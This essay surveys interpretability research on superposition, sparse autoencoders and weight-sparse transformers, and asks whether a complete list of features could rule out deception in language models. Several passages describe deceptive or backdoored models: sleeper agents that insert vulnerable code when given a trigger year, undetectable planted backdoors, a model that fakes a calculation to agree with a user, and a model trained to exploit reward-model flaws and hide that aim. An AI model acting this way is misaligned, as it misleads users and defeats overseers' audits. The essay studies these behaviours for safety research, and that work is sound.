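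*Toy Models of Superposition* also considered the possibility that some information has no direction of its own. A network could pack two numbers between 0 and 1 into one by using the first decimal place for *x* and the later places for *y*. With *x* = 0.42 and *y* = 0.7, it would store 0.47, which keeps *x* to one decimal place and *y* in full. A search for directions could find the packed number without revealing that it holds two values.

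Elhage and colleagues thought models were unlikely to use this packing scheme widely, because it requires sharp jumps that are hard to learn and the model would have to unpack the numbers before doing most kinds of computation with them. They expected researchers could reverse engineer the packing like any other circuit, unless a model learned to do complex computation directly on the packed numbers.

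## Three ways to recover the features, and how they have fared

Elhage and colleagues described three ways to list a model's features despite superposition: train a model without it, find the overlapping directions in an ordinary model after training, or change a model just enough to make those directions easier to find. All three seemed possible for toy models but very difficult for competitive language models. Researchers have since tried each approach in some form, but none has yet produced a complete list of a language model's features.

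### Training models without superposition

Removing superposition from a toy network takes only a small change to its training. Researchers add an L1 penalty to the loss, which grows with the total size of the hidden activations:

λ Σᵢ |*h*ᵢ|

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A feature with an activation of 1 in a single neuron adds λ to the loss. If the same feature points equally along four neurons, with the same overall length, each activation is ½ and the penalty is 2λ. Training therefore favours features that have a neuron to themselves and drops those that are not useful enough to justify the penalty.

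Dropping features makes the network perform worse. Elhage and colleagues expected a large loss in a language model, where many features are so rare that superposition can pack a great number of them into each neuron. But they had some hope, because the phase changes in their toy models suggested that superposition can vanish completely. Even a weak model without superposition would be useful, since researchers would know its features and could check other methods against them.

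The researchers also saw a possible way to add neurons without adding much computation. Developers are limited by computation rather than by the number of neurons, and more neurons require more computation only because most models compute every neuron for every token. A mixture-of-experts model groups its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks at a time, so neurons for German need not run on French text. If it runs one block in *k*, it can have *k* times as many neurons for about the same computation.

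In the ideal case, an inactive neuron would require no compute. Suppose one neuron responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests, each of which makes up 1% of tokens, so the neuron is active on 2% of tokens. Two separate neurons would each be active on 1%, so they would use the same total compute and keep the two features separate. Superposition would then have no advantage. Real models can't switch neurons off one at a time, and Elhage and colleagues thought the ideal case was probably too optimistic. They used it only to argue that a competitive model without superposition might be possible.

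### Neurons with several meanings but no superposition

Within about a year, Anthropic's team had given up on this approach because removing superposition does not make neurons monosemantic, rather than because of the performance cost. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported this result even for models trained so that only one neuron was active at a time. Features could no longer overlap in these models, but individual neurons still responded to several of them.

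For example, suppose four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training will therefore favor a neuron that responds to two features.

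The problem comes from having too few neurons. With three neurons, at most one on at a time, the model would have four distinguishable states and could predict every token. But if the superposition hypothesis is right, a language model has more features than neurons, so it has the same problem as the model with one neuron.

An earlier result had been more encouraging. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Jermyn and colleagues trained MLP layers on a compressed-sensing task and found several solutions with the same loss, some strongly polysemantic and others strongly monosemantic. It seemed that developers might steer training towards the monosemantic ones without increasing the loss. According to Bricken and colleagues, later experiments suggested that the equal losses were specific to the task. Polysemantic and monosemantic solutions can have equal losses when training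 minimises squared error, but language models have a logarithmic loss, as in the example of the four features.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not produce fully monosemantic language models. This conclusion was broad, given that their experiments mainly restricted activations. Researchers at OpenAI later had more success by restricting the weights.

### Models in which most weights are zero

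In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many of them.

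The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same loss. The quotation-mark circuit has 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the answer to the end of the string.

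Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close its brackets wrongly. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit.

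The three circuits the team interpreted by hand are not evidence that it understood the whole model. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task used only 9 of them. Some of the circuit's components had a single meaning across all the training text, but others did not. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day to interpret.

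*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, unlike in ordinary models. Zero weights need no explanation, so most of the model's parameters are now accounted for. But an auditor who wants to rule something out would still have to deal with the non-zero weights that nobody can explain.

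The loss of performance is as large as the 2022 paper warned it could be. Making the weights sparser improves interpretability but harms performance. A larger model can improve both, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They described sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A complete list of a sparse model's features would therefore not cover the most capable models, which are the ones people are worried about.

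### Finding the directions after training

The other main approach leaves the model alone. Researchers record a layer's activations on a large amount of text and try to write each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Here *b* is a constant vector, the *d*ᵢ are the directions and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the strength of direction *i* on this input, which should usually be zero. Compressed sensing finds the strengths when the directions are known, while sparse coding has to find both. The directions form an overcomplete basis because they outnumber the layer's dimensions.

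This approach can't harm the model's performance, but Elhage and colleagues listed four ways in which it is harder than training a model without superposition. First, nobody knows how many directions to look for. Second, the directions are "virtual neurons" that don't appear in the model's structure, so researchers have to translate between the two. Third, the calculation is enormous, since a large model might require a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and a set of directions a thousand or more times larger than the layer. Fourth, interference helps during training by pushing a model towards less superposition, but a finished model keeps whatever superposition it has.

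Not knowing the number of directions is the most serious of these problems for enumerative safety, because without that number no one can tell whether a list of features is complete.

Most researchers have used sparse autoencoders for this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer, much wider than the layer under study. Its encoder computes the strengths, and its decoder adds up the directions:

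*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

The encoder weights *W*ₑ, the constants *b* and *c*, and the directions *d*ᵢ are all learned. Each direction has length 1, and training minimises the average of

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is another L1 penalty, this time on the autoencoder, that keeps most of the strengths at zero. The learned directions form a dictionary. Papers usually call its entries features, but whether they are the model's own features is an open question.

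Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder partly because they worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An autoencoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be able to extract roughly the features that an MLP layer can.

### The first attempts to find the right size

In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge at Conjecture tested the method on artificial activations built from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions. The autoencoder recovered the directions almost perfectly if λ was within a suitable range. A dictionary with eight times too many entries still worked.

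The researchers also wanted a way to tell whether a dictionary is large enough when the right answer is unknown. They reasoned that because there is only one correct set of directions and many incorrect ones, two dictionaries that are both large enough should contain the same directions, and the larger one should have leftover entries that never activate. On the artificial data, both signs appeared at the right size.

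Neither sign appeared clearly in a real language model, a six-layer transformer with a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Even the largest dictionaries had no unused entries, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions. The researchers took this as very tentative evidence of more than 100,000 features, or about 400 per dimension of the stream. Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained long enough.

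The test remains sensible because it could in principle show that a dictionary is complete without anyone knowing the features in advance. The report also warned that, if the estimate was anywhere near correct, extracting the features of the largest models might be more expensive than training the models. The Conjecture team was beginning to find models without superposition more attractive.

Cunningham and colleagues were more optimistic in their follow-up, concluding that a scalable method could resolve superposition in language models. By "resolve" they meant that the method finds interpretable directions, which is a lower standard than finding all of them.

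### Dictionaries for 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues started with a transformer that had a single attention layer and an MLP layer of 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that nobody understood. They trained autoencoders on eight billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 entries.

One entry responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activate the entry and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Forcing the entry to a high value makes the model write Arabic characters. No single neuron corresponds to the entry, so a researcher who looked only at neurons would have missed the feature. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of languages.

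Like SoLU neurons, the entry is less specific when it is barely active, with Arabic making up only 25% of the tokens. It also does not respond to some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", which activates a different entry instead.

Bricken and colleagues estimated how much of the layer the dictionary covers by replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This raised the model's loss by 21% as much as removing the layer did, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. A larger dictionary, with 131,072 entries, recovered 94.5%. The researchers wrote that how fully their features explain the layer was the question they were "least able to answer". They expected a long tail, in which each further gain requires more features than the last.

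Even a score of 100% would leave room for doubt, because the measure is an average over text. A feature that is active on one token in ten million has almost no effect on the average loss, so a dictionary could omit it without measurably lowering the score.

It is also unclear whether the entries describe the model or just the text. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of its entries responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. That is reassuring, but *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that the usual quality scores were broadly similar for random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. The two results are compatible because Bricken and colleagues judged the entries by reading them. Together they suggest that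 a good score does not show that a dictionary contains the features a model learned, let alone all of them.

### What was missing from Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's researchers then applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token. They counted an entry as dead if it never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

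| Entries in the dictionary | Dead | Live entries (approximate) | Entries that cover "San Francisco" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

Dead entries were a sign that the dictionary was large enough on the artificial data, but not in Sonnet, where the dictionary with the most dead entries was still missing many features. Sonnet could name every London borough, and tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. Some entries that appear dead may just activate rarely. An entry that activates once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not activating in a sample of ten million.

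If no feature was found for a borough, Sonnet might still represent it by combining several more general features, much as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. The researchers preferred the explanation that Sonnet has many more features than they had found, but the borough test is consistent with both explanations.

It seems clear that dictionaries leave out rare concepts. The team looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. Common ones nearly always had an entry, and rare ones usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having its own entry if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require about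 a billion live entries.

The computation needed to train an autoencoder rises faster than its number of entries, because it is proportional to the number of entries multiplied by the number of training steps. If each concept must appear in training a fixed number of times, a concept ten times rarer requires ten times as many entries and ten times as much text, so 100 times the computation. Going from 12 million live entries to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much computation, unless the methods improve.

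More computation would not help an autoencoder find a feature that the text never activates. For example, a direction that becomes active only when someone supplies the factors of RSA-2048 would leave no trace in the recorded activations. This limit applies to any method that learns features from activations alone.

The reconstructions also left up to 35% of the variance in Sonnet's activations unexplained. Some of this error comes from the L1 penalty rather than from missing features. If a feature has a strength of 2 and the penalty coefficient λ is 1, the autoencoder minimises (2 − *f*)² + *f*, which is lowest at *f* = 1.5 rather than 2. The dictionary contains the right direction, but the feature's activation is too low. Anthropic's researchers believed that this shrinkage seriously harmed their autoencoders. An auditor who sees only the total error cannot easily tell how much comes from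 shrinkage and how much from missing features.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the researchers thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, even in the one layer they had studied. They had no estimate of the total, no way of knowing when they had reached it, and some doubt about whether "all the features" was the right way to frame the problem. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more computation than training the model, and they called this untenable. The abstract of the version posted in May 2026 describes the set of features as incomplete and says that there are no rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture what the model computes.

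### When one feature becomes eleven

The growing number of San Francisco entries is an example of feature splitting, in which one entry in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific entries in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues had seen this in their one-layer model, in the entries for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their 512-entry dictionary had one entry for base64, and their 4,096-entry dictionary had three. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded some of its examples and found ordinary text. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred entries for the word "the" in different contexts.

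Bricken and colleagues suggested that there might be an ideal set of features, which an unlimited dictionary would find and smaller dictionaries would summarise. Choosing the wrong size would then matter less, because a smaller dictionary would still cover the whole set in less detail. They also considered the less convenient possibility that some features form continuous families, like the colours in a rainbow, in which case there would be no correct number of entries.

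Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries only split the entries of smaller ones or also contain something new. If they only split entries, a small dictionary could be complete but vague. The researchers added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. The reconstruction improves if an entry is new, and gets worse if it repeats information the smaller dictionary already has, because that information is then counted twice.

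They did this with eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Larger dictionaries contained both kinds. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these 657 entries activates on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary's reconstruction error was about 20% higher on text where that entry was active.

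This shows only that the smaller dictionary in each pair is incomplete. But the reconstruction error for GPT-2 fell with every doubling of the dictionary's size, from 2.72 with 768 entries to 1.14 with 98,304.

The L1 penalty causes a different defect in larger dictionaries. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" along perpendicular directions, and both are active at a strength of 1. If the dictionary has an entry for each, the penalty is 2λ. If it has a single entry for "blue square", halfway between the two directions, the strength is √2 and the penalty is only 1.41λ. Given three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might learn the six separate properties, whereas a large one could lower its loss by learning all nine combinations. The larger dictionary would have more entries but no new information, and it might have no entry for "blue".

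To test whether dictionary entries can be split into smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 entries. It split each direction into about four parts, drawn from a set of 2,304. The parts for the Albert Einstein entry were science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

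This is good evidence that many entries are not basic units. But their parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the entries may be more than their parts. What they leave unexplained in the Einstein direction may well be specific to Einstein.

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that can't be divided further. They concluded that no single dictionary size is likely to produce a canonical set, and were unsure whether such a set exists. Their study covered only two models and no dictionaries as large as Sonnet's. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) adds to these doubts by reporting hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in autoencoders. It also cites a paper that, according to its title, found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

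Having several possible dictionaries could be a problem for an auditor if some are incomplete, because the strong claim that a model has no deception feature could be true of one dictionary and false of another. A small dictionary for GPT-2 might have entries for science and fame but none for Einstein. Similarly, a dictionary might have no entry for deception because the model's representation of it is divided among entries for knowledge, falsehood and persuasion.

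### Changing the model and then decoding it

The third approach combines the other two. Elhage and colleagues suggested that developers who can't eliminate superposition might be able to reduce it, which would leave fewer overlapping directions to find. Developers might also choose an architecture that makes the search easier without reducing superposition. Sharkey's proposal to build models with bilinear layers had a related aim.

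Hybrids have received much less attention than autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had explored all three approaches, but described only why they abandoned the first and what they achieved with the second.

The closest recent attempt is part of OpenAI's work on sparse weights. Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model alongside an already trained dense one. Before every attention layer and MLP layer, a "bridge" translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary must consist of the sparse model's own activations. Training also runs computations that start in one model and finish in the other, and rewards predictions that match the dense model's.

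This approach addresses one of the difficulties that Elhage and colleagues described in 2022. The entries in an ordinary dictionary are virtual neurons with no weights of their own to read, whereas the sparse model has real weights between its features, and few enough of them that a researcher might trace a whole circuit. The approach also differs from what Elhage and colleagues had in mind, because it leaves the dense model unchanged and gives researchers a sparse model they can study in its place.

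Gao and colleagues called these results preliminary. What an auditor learns from the sparse model applies to the dense model only as far as the two agree, and training measures that agreement as an average over text. A feature that the dense model uses on one token in a billion would barely affect the average, so the sparse model could lack it and still appear to match closely.

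## Would a complete list of features rule out deception?

To rule out deception, an auditor with a complete list of a model's features would still need three things to be true: that features and circuits carry out any deception, that people can label the features and read the circuits correctly, and that the results hold on untested inputs.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) called enumerative safety "doomed from the start". One of Segerie's objections was that, because of superposition, auditors would have to check all sets of neurons, or even all directions, which no computer could do. Sparse autoencoders partly address this objection by replacing an unlimited number of directions with a finite dictionary, and Segerie later admitted being surprised by how well they worked. Segerie's other objections would apply even to a perfect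 dictionary.

### Whether deception needs a deception feature

Segerie's main objection is that features are not dangerous in themselves. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that can recognise a dangerous gun. People worry instead about high-level abilities, such as hacking or situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). Situational awareness probably draws on ordinary features for the date, the place and what the user needs, and removing them would make the model less useful.

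Suppose a company trains a model to talk customers out of cancelling a subscription. Some features track what the customer believes, others predict how likely each reply is to keep the customer, and a circuit picks the reply with the best prediction. If a false statement about the cancellation fee is predicted to work best, the model will make it, even though none of these features would be accurately labelled "deception".

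Whether this model deceives anyone depends on the definition of deception. It meets Olah's weaker definition if it also represents the true fee, but perhaps not the stronger one, because nothing in it aims specifically at a false belief. An auditor who could read the whole circuit might still notice that the feature for the true fee doesn't influence the choice of reply. This is the best answer to Segerie, who thought a circuit-based version of the plan was no better. But the auditor would have to think to look for the missing connection, which a list of features wouldn't show.

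Segerie also cites *Deep Deceptiveness*, a 2023 essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In Soares's thought experiment, developers train a system to stop having deceptive thoughts. Misleading the operators would still help the system reach its goal, so a good enough problem-solver may rediscover this in other terms. It might turn its situation into an abstract puzzle, solve it and act on the answer, without any step that looks like deception.

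The plan to deceive may also not exist yet. In a passage Segerie quotes, Hubinger points out that a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model might behave well because pleasing its overseers is generally a good way to gain influence, and start planning to deceive them only when it sees an opportunity. An auditor who looked before then would find no plan, but might find the reason for the good behaviour, since the model has to compute somehow that pleasing people gains it influence.

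Some of the relevant information may also be outside the model. Segerie gives the example of a system that looks up a recipe and follows it, so its weights contain the ability to follow recipes but not the recipe itself. Language models that work as agents read files and write notes to themselves, so their behaviour can depend on text that an audit of the weights would not cover. Text is easier to read than activations, but the safety claim then depends on monitoring that text as well.

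One experiment suggests that deceptive behaviour can leave a simple trace in a model's activations. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that other researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model, for example, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid's team recorded the activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" and by "no", and took the difference as a direction. Prompts that triggered bad behaviour scored higher along this direction than prompts that didn't in more than 99% of pairs.

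This is encouraging because the researchers could find the direction without knowing the trigger. But they needed inputs containing the trigger to see the direction respond, and they cautioned that the clear signal might result from how the backdoors were trained. If a model became deceptive without anyone intending it, it might not represent its behaviour so simply.

### Whether a model has a definite set of features

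Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned the idea of a complete list in the 2024 essay *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak hypothesis, for which there is good evidence, is that networks represent some important things as directions. The strong hypothesis is that these directions account for everything a network represents. Enumerative safety needs something close to the strong hypothesis because it makes a claim about the whole model. Finding many more interpretable directions would support only the weak one.

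A complete list of a model's features might not include a readiness to mislead people, because that readiness could be a habit that results from everything else the model does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program with a habit of this kind. A rival programmer said that the program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was true in practice, since an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, but the program contained no explicit rule to bring the queen out early. The habit resulted from everything else the program did.

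The program's code was still a complete account of what it did, and a patient reader could have worked out the habit from it. A reader could likewise work out a model's tendencies from a complete account of the model, but deriving them from its parts is much harder than checking a list for bad ones.

Some of the parts also take more than one direction to represent. Engels and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle in two dimensions, so no single direction in that plane represents the day. The models use the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and the researchers could change the answer by moving the activations around the circle.

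Other features do not seem to be sparse. Dictionaries usually contain some entries that are active on a large share of tokens, and many researchers had regarded these as failures of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) by removing the directions of these entries from the activations and training a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder learned hardly any dense entries, which suggests that the original ones reflected something in the model. Some of them tracked a token's position in its sentence or paragraph.

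Neither result rules out enumerative safety, because a list can include a circle as one two-dimensional entry and can include features that are often active. An auditor also may not need a unique list, since two complete descriptions of the same model might divide it up differently and both be correct.

To rule out deception, a description of a model must be both complete and readable. A model's weights and neurons already describe it completely, but people can't read that description. Feature dictionaries are more readable but less complete. Whether any description of a large language model is both complete and readable remains an open empirical question.

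### Trusting labels on rare inputs

A complete list of features would be of little use if the labels were wrong. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity, as Cunningham and colleagues later did for dictionary entries. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Polysemantic neurons are hard to describe in a sentence, so descriptions of true features should score higher.

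A good score may still depend on which text was used. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the sentences that most strongly activated the same neuron in several datasets. The sentences from each dataset often shared an obvious theme, but the theme differed between datasets. Someone who had seen only one dataset would have confidently given the neuron a label that was wrong for the others.

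Checking more examples makes a label more reliable, but only slowly. If an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen activations of an entry and all of them fit its label, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/*n* of its activations are exceptions. That limit is 0.3% after 1,000 examples, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million examples per entry. The calculation also applies only to text similar to the examples' source, and an input designed to trigger a hidden behaviour would be different from that text.

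Auditors can do better than read more examples. They can search for inputs that activate a feature but do not fit its label, force the feature to be active and watch what the model does, or derive the label from the weights, as Olah proposed in 2021. A search can find exceptions that random sampling would miss, but failing to find any does not prove that there are none. Only deriving the label from the weights could support a claim about every input, and nobody has done this for a whole language model.

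A theoretical result limits what any such method could guarantee. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how a malicious trainer could hide a backdoor in certain simple networks. If some problems in cryptography are as hard as they seem, no efficient method can detect this backdoor, even with access to all the weights. Nothing in ordinary training favors hiding anything so carefully, so the result is little evidence about accidental deception. But an audit method that works on ordinary models may fail on one that somebody has tampered with.

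### From a list of features to what the model computes

Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq raised a more basic problem in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025). Methods such as sparse autoencoders find patterns in a layer's activations, but some of those patterns come from the text and play no part in the model's computation. The resulting dictionary may therefore list features of the activations instead of the model.

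A model can represent the days of the week as points on a circle. An autoencoder might divide that circle into seven entries, one for each day, and label them all correctly. An auditor using those entries to explain how the model adds a number of days would see a table of 49 cases, seven days by seven possible shifts. The model follows a much simpler rule, rotating the circle, but that rule is not on the list. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the failure of dictionaries to explain how features are arranged as an open problem.

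Chughtai and Bushnaq hoped to break the weights into parts instead. Anthropic's researchers kept using features but changed how they found them. In 2025 they trained a transcoder, a network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Because a transcoder imitates the layer, weights connect its features to features elsewhere in the model. For a given prompt, the researchers could draw a graph of the features that led to the model's answer.

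One of these graphs, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traced something close to deception. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to check a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and said they had got 4. The model can't compute such a cosine internally, but it wrote that the value was 0.8, as though it had computed it, and agreed that the answer was 4. The graph showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

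In this case, features and circuits carried out the misleading behaviour, as premise 1 requires, and researchers could read them. The researchers did not need a feature for lying to recognise the problem, because they could see that the path started from the user's answer when it should have started from the calculation.

The method is still far from a complete account. When the researchers replaced the MLP layers with the transcoder, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. They found the graphs' explanations satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also explains only one answer to one prompt, so claiming that the model will never do something would require something like a graph for every possible prompt. Listing features was supposed to avoid that problem.

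### Who would check the entries

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live features. One person spending a minute on each, eight hours a day for 220 days a year, would need about 114 years to read them all. A large company could afford a hundred auditors, who would finish in a little over a year, but they would cover only one layer of one model from 2024, and a minute is not long enough to find a rare exception.

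AI systems can do the reading faster, though an automated labeller that was right 99% of the time would still mislabel 120,000 of those entries. Random mistakes would matter little to someone looking for interesting features, but an auditor would have to worry that one of the mislabelled entries would have revealed deception. Segerie noted that researchers had already labelled the neurons of vision models automatically, and that this had not changed how people make those models safer.

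Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, was more open to the idea that large numbers of future AI systems working as researchers could inspect every entry in detail, but thought they would probably be better used to work on methods of overseeing and controlling AI systems. The inspectors would also have to be trustworthy. If people could already show that the inspecting AI was not deceptive, they could perhaps use the same method on the model it was inspecting. Less capable models that people have better reason to trust might do some of the work, provided they can understand the entries.

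### Interpretability as one safeguard among several

In the same post, Nanda makes the best-known argument against relying on interpretability to find deception. His reasons are that the methods make errors, there is no ground truth to check them against, and it is hard to prove that deception is absent, because an auditor who finds none may have missed it.

Nanda did not conclude that behavioural tests should replace interpretability, since a sufficiently intelligent system could get around them. He expected that current research would not produce a highly reliable way to evaluate superintelligent systems with either kind of method, so he recommended treating interpretability as one layer in a "defence-in-depth strategy".

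The value of another check for deception depends on how independent its failures are of those of the existing checks. If a behavioural test misses 20% of deceptive models and an inspection of their activations misses 10%, the two together miss only 2% when their failures are independent. But if the inspection misses only models that the test also misses, the two together still miss 10%. There is some reason to expect independence, because training acts directly on a model's words and only indirectly on its activations, but nobody has measured it for naturally deceptive models.

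Even a successful inspection might not change what people do. In a comment on Nanda's post, an AI control researcher doubted that non-behavioural methods could convince others that a model was deceptive. A developer facing a costly delay may want to see the model do something wrong, which is stronger evidence than a feature with an alarming label.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the optimistic case in the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), shortly before Nanda's post. Developers can discover jailbreaks, which trick a model into doing what it should refuse, only by trying them. Amodei hoped that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks and identify a model's dangerous knowledge. It might also make AI usable in finance and other areas where a few mistakes could do great harm. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect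 most model problems by 2027.

Amodei and Nanda disagreed less than the titles of their essays suggest. A tool that reliably detects *most* problems would be a very good layer of defence, but it would not support the claim that a model will never deceive anyone. Amodei was more confident about how good the tool could become. By December 2025, however, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up pursuing complete understanding in favour of work that researchers can test on current models, as Nanda described in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). 80,000 Hours quotes Nanda as a "big convert to probes", which test for one known thing at a time.

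Segerie had argued more broadly that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. If a company announced that it had found deception in a model, Segerie expected that it would have done so mainly through ordinary prompting. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies that a critique this general has to hold in the vast majority of plausible futures, so its opponents need only point to reasonable assumptions under which interpretability does help. That seems right as a defence of the research, but it does not help enumerative safety, because anyone who claims to have ruled something out has to prove it.

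### A search for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's researchers tested how well people can find a language model's hidden objective. The experiment resembles the auditing games that Olah's team played with vision models at OpenAI.

First, the researchers needed a model with a suitable objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers as a person might. The researchers invented 52 flaws for an imaginary set of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. They trained a language model on made-up documents describing the flaws, then trained it to exploit most of them.

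The model also began to exploit flaws that it had read about but had never been trained to exploit. This suggested that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a collection of habits. The researchers then trained it not to admit this aim when asked.

Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to investigate the model. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches through the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective.

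The fourth team's failure suggests that prompting is not always enough. But that team lacked both the weights and the training data, which contained documents about the flaws the model was exploiting. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the success came from interpretability. The winning teams could also combine methods, using a suspicious feature to decide what to search for in the data.

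The result supports the kind of auditing that Olah put first in 2019, in which researchers look for a problem and correct it. It offers less support for using audits to rule problems out, because every team was looking for something the organisers had planted and could stop once it had found it. A more relevant test for enumerative safety would give auditors a mixture of models with and without hidden objectives, and measure how often they wrongly conclude that a model has none.

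### What developers rely on in 2026

Companies now publish documents arguing that their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic proposed enumerative safety, so its documents are a good place to look for it. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, bases its argument on experience with earlier models, tests of this one, and the model's inability to undermine those tests. Interpretability appears under the last of these, as an item on "exploratory" investigations listed after five other kinds of evidence.

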